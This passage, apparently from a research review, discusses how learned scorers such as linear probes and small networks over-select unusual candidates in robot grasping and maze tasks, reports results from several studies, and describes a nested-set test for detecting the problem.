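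Linear probes can easily make errors of this kind. A probe learns its weights from typical activations, but its score rises without limit as activations move further in the direction of those weights. An unusual candidate can therefore get an extremely high score for reasons unrelated to success. Mapping the scores to values between 0 and 1 with a logistic curve doesn't help, because their order stays the same and the selector picks the same candidate.

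Hong and colleagues found a similar decline in their grasping task. A small neural network trained on outcomes from 16 labelled episodes did best with only two candidates. With the full set, its success rate fell to 43.7%, below the 47.5% for random choice. Decision trees trained on the same labels kept improving on random choice, so the decline depends on the model as well as the data.

Better training signals improved results in both studies. In a maze task, Singh compared critics with the same architecture and found that training them to predict value halved their normalised regret, from 0.66 to 0.33 (random choice scores about 1). Hong and colleagues trained a second model to recognise success from recordings of finished grasps, used it to score many unlabelled recordings, and trained the same small network on those scores. With the full set of candidates, the network then succeeded 60.9%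 of the time.

Researchers can check for over-selection by giving a probe nested sets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates and plotting the average score and average true outcome of its choices. When Zhang and colleagues went from 8 to 32 candidates, the guided arm's lead over random choice rose from 10 to 14 points on the push plate task and fell from 4 to −2 on the wine rack task, but with 50 attempts per arm these changes could easily be noise. Their selector could also mask over-selection, because each extra candidate raises the chance that the simulator finds a movement that finishes the task. Success could keep rising while the probe's own choices got worse, so this test has to use the probe alone.
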